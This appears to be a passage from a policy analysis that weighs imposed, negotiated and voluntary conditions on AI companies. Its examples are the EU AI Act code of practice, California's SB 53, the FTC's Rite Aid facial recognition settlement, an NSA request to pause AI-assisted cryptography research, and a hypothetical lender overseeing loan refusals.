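Some conditions combine the three types. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that supply general-purpose models, such as documenting how they trained them, and adds more for the most capable models. Independent experts drafted the EU's Code of Practice in consultation with companies and campaign groups, and it appeared in July 2025. A company that signs the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. Stelling and colleagues explain that the company must then give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria.

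AI companies can choose whether to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but they must comply with the AI Act either way. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both must show in some other way that they meet the duties covered by the parts they did not sign, and they risk fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if they break the Act.

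In Segerson and Miceli's terms, the probability of legislation is 100%, and the code offers a cheaper and clearer way to comply. Companies could influence the code during drafting but could not veto it. Companies that don't sign are still bound by the law, so they cannot undercut the signatories as holdouts did under the voluntary frameworks.

The code is addressed to developers and helps deployers only indirectly, for example by requiring signatories to give information to companies that build on their models. A similar code for deployers could work for the duties in Article 26. These require Halden to assign competent people to oversee its system but do not specify how many refusals one person can properly review in a day, which lenders know more about than officials do.

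California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues report that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The state requires companies to keep their commitments but lets them decide most of what they commit to. A cautious lawyer would advise a company to promise as little as possible, so the statute may make commitments more reliable but less ambitious.

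### Rite Aid's settlement

Between 2012 and 2020, the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that Rite Aid had not properly tested the system's accuracy, had used poor-quality images and had not trained its staff to expect false matches. Staff followed customers around stores, searched them or called the police because of wrong matches, and the FTC said this happened more often in areas where most residents were not white.

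In December 2023 Rite Aid agreed to a settlement that banned it for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance. It also had to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms built from them. If the company later used a similar system, it would have to test the system, tell customers about it and stop using it if the company could not control the risks.

Rite Aid's settlement with the FTC is hard to place among the three types. It was a negotiated condition by the test used earlier for Larkspur, because the company's lawyers could bargain over the text. But they did so with a complaint against the company already drafted, and Rite Aid said it fundamentally disagreed with the allegations. Once in force, the terms bound Rite Aid like an imposed condition, since the FTC can seek penalties in court if a company breaks an order.

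The terms of the FTC's order against Rite Aid were far more exact than any of the White House commitments, because the FTC had investigated one company's conduct in detail. But the order came more than three years after Rite Aid says it stopped using its facial recognition system, so it compensated nobody and probably changed little in the stores. It also bound only Rite Aid, although lawyers for other retailers could read it as a list of what to avoid.

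Rite Aid's history shows the risk of relying on settlements alone. It settled an earlier FTC case in 2010 by promising to protect customers' personal information, and in 2023 the FTC alleged that it had broken that order too. The chain closed its last stores in 2025, long before the five-year ban would have ended.

### A request to pause research

Governments can also ask deployers to accept conditions voluntarily. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described how the company's researchers had used a Claude model to find better attacks on two cryptographic methods. One attack significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. The other worked against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used encryption method of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use.

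In early December, the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team in contact with the agency. The companies' public reply on December 5, *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), announced no pause. It said they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

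The agency seems to have quickly got part of what it wanted, but the companies chose which part. They had already told the government about the weaknesses, so they may well have restricted access without being asked. The request also concerned what two developers did in their own laboratories, and a deployer asked to change a product that is already earning money might be less willing to comply. If the agency believes a pause is necessary, it will need a legal power to order one.

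### The case for negotiation

The best argument for negotiation is that the deployer knows things the other side does not. When Anthropic redesigned its 30-day data rule with its business customers, it kept its monitoring while letting them keep control of their data. Anthropic probably would not have found this solution alone.

Negotiation may also make deployers more willing to comply, because people put more effort into rules they helped write. Short and Toffel's finding about commitments made without explicit threats gives this some support, since it suggests that willingness matters. But the facilities they studied also did better under close surveillance, and those with bad records mostly did not follow through. Goodwill therefore seems to help most with deployers that were already fairly reliable.

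The people a condition protects are usually absent from the negotiations. Halden and its software supplier could agree that a loan officer need only glance at each refusal, which would suit them both and leave the applicants worse off. Anthropic's ordinary subscribers likewise kept the original data rule.

Talks can also fail, as they did between Anthropic and the Department of War. Each side understood the other's position well but disagreed about who should decide, so more information would not have helped.

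### The case for imposition

Imposed conditions bind deployers that would refuse negotiated or voluntary ones. Eight companies that had promised in Seoul to publish a framework had not done so 18 months later, and the summit declaration gave nobody the power to make them. Meta could decline to sign the EU's code, but the Act still applied to it. Short and Toffel found that companies with the worst records were the least likely to keep their promises, and these are the ones a regulator most needs to bind.

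Some companies want legal requirements that also bind their rivals. OpenAI asked California to add rules to SB 53 after its own security incidents (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. OpenAI may want a law because it would hold competitors to safety work that none of them could credibly promise alone. It may also expect to bear the cost more easily than smaller companies, so its support doesn't prove the rules would be good.

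Responsible Care is only indirect evidence for imposing conditions. The dirtier companies did join the programme, but nobody checked what they did afterwards. A law can have the same weakness, as with New York City's rules on hiring software.

Imposed rules also work less well when the authority knows too little. An official who has never seen a loan officer at work might require ten minutes of review for every refusal, which would be far too long for an application with no income listed and too short for one from a self-employed applicant with three businesses.

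A regulator can combine imposed and negotiated conditions by setting a strict rule that applies unless a deployer negotiates a better one. By default, Halden would have to spend ten minutes on every refusal. If it could show that sorting refusals by difficulty caught as many errors, the regulator could approve that instead, publish the terms so that other lenders could adopt them, and keep inspecting. The ten-minute rule would still apply to any lender that refused to negotiate.
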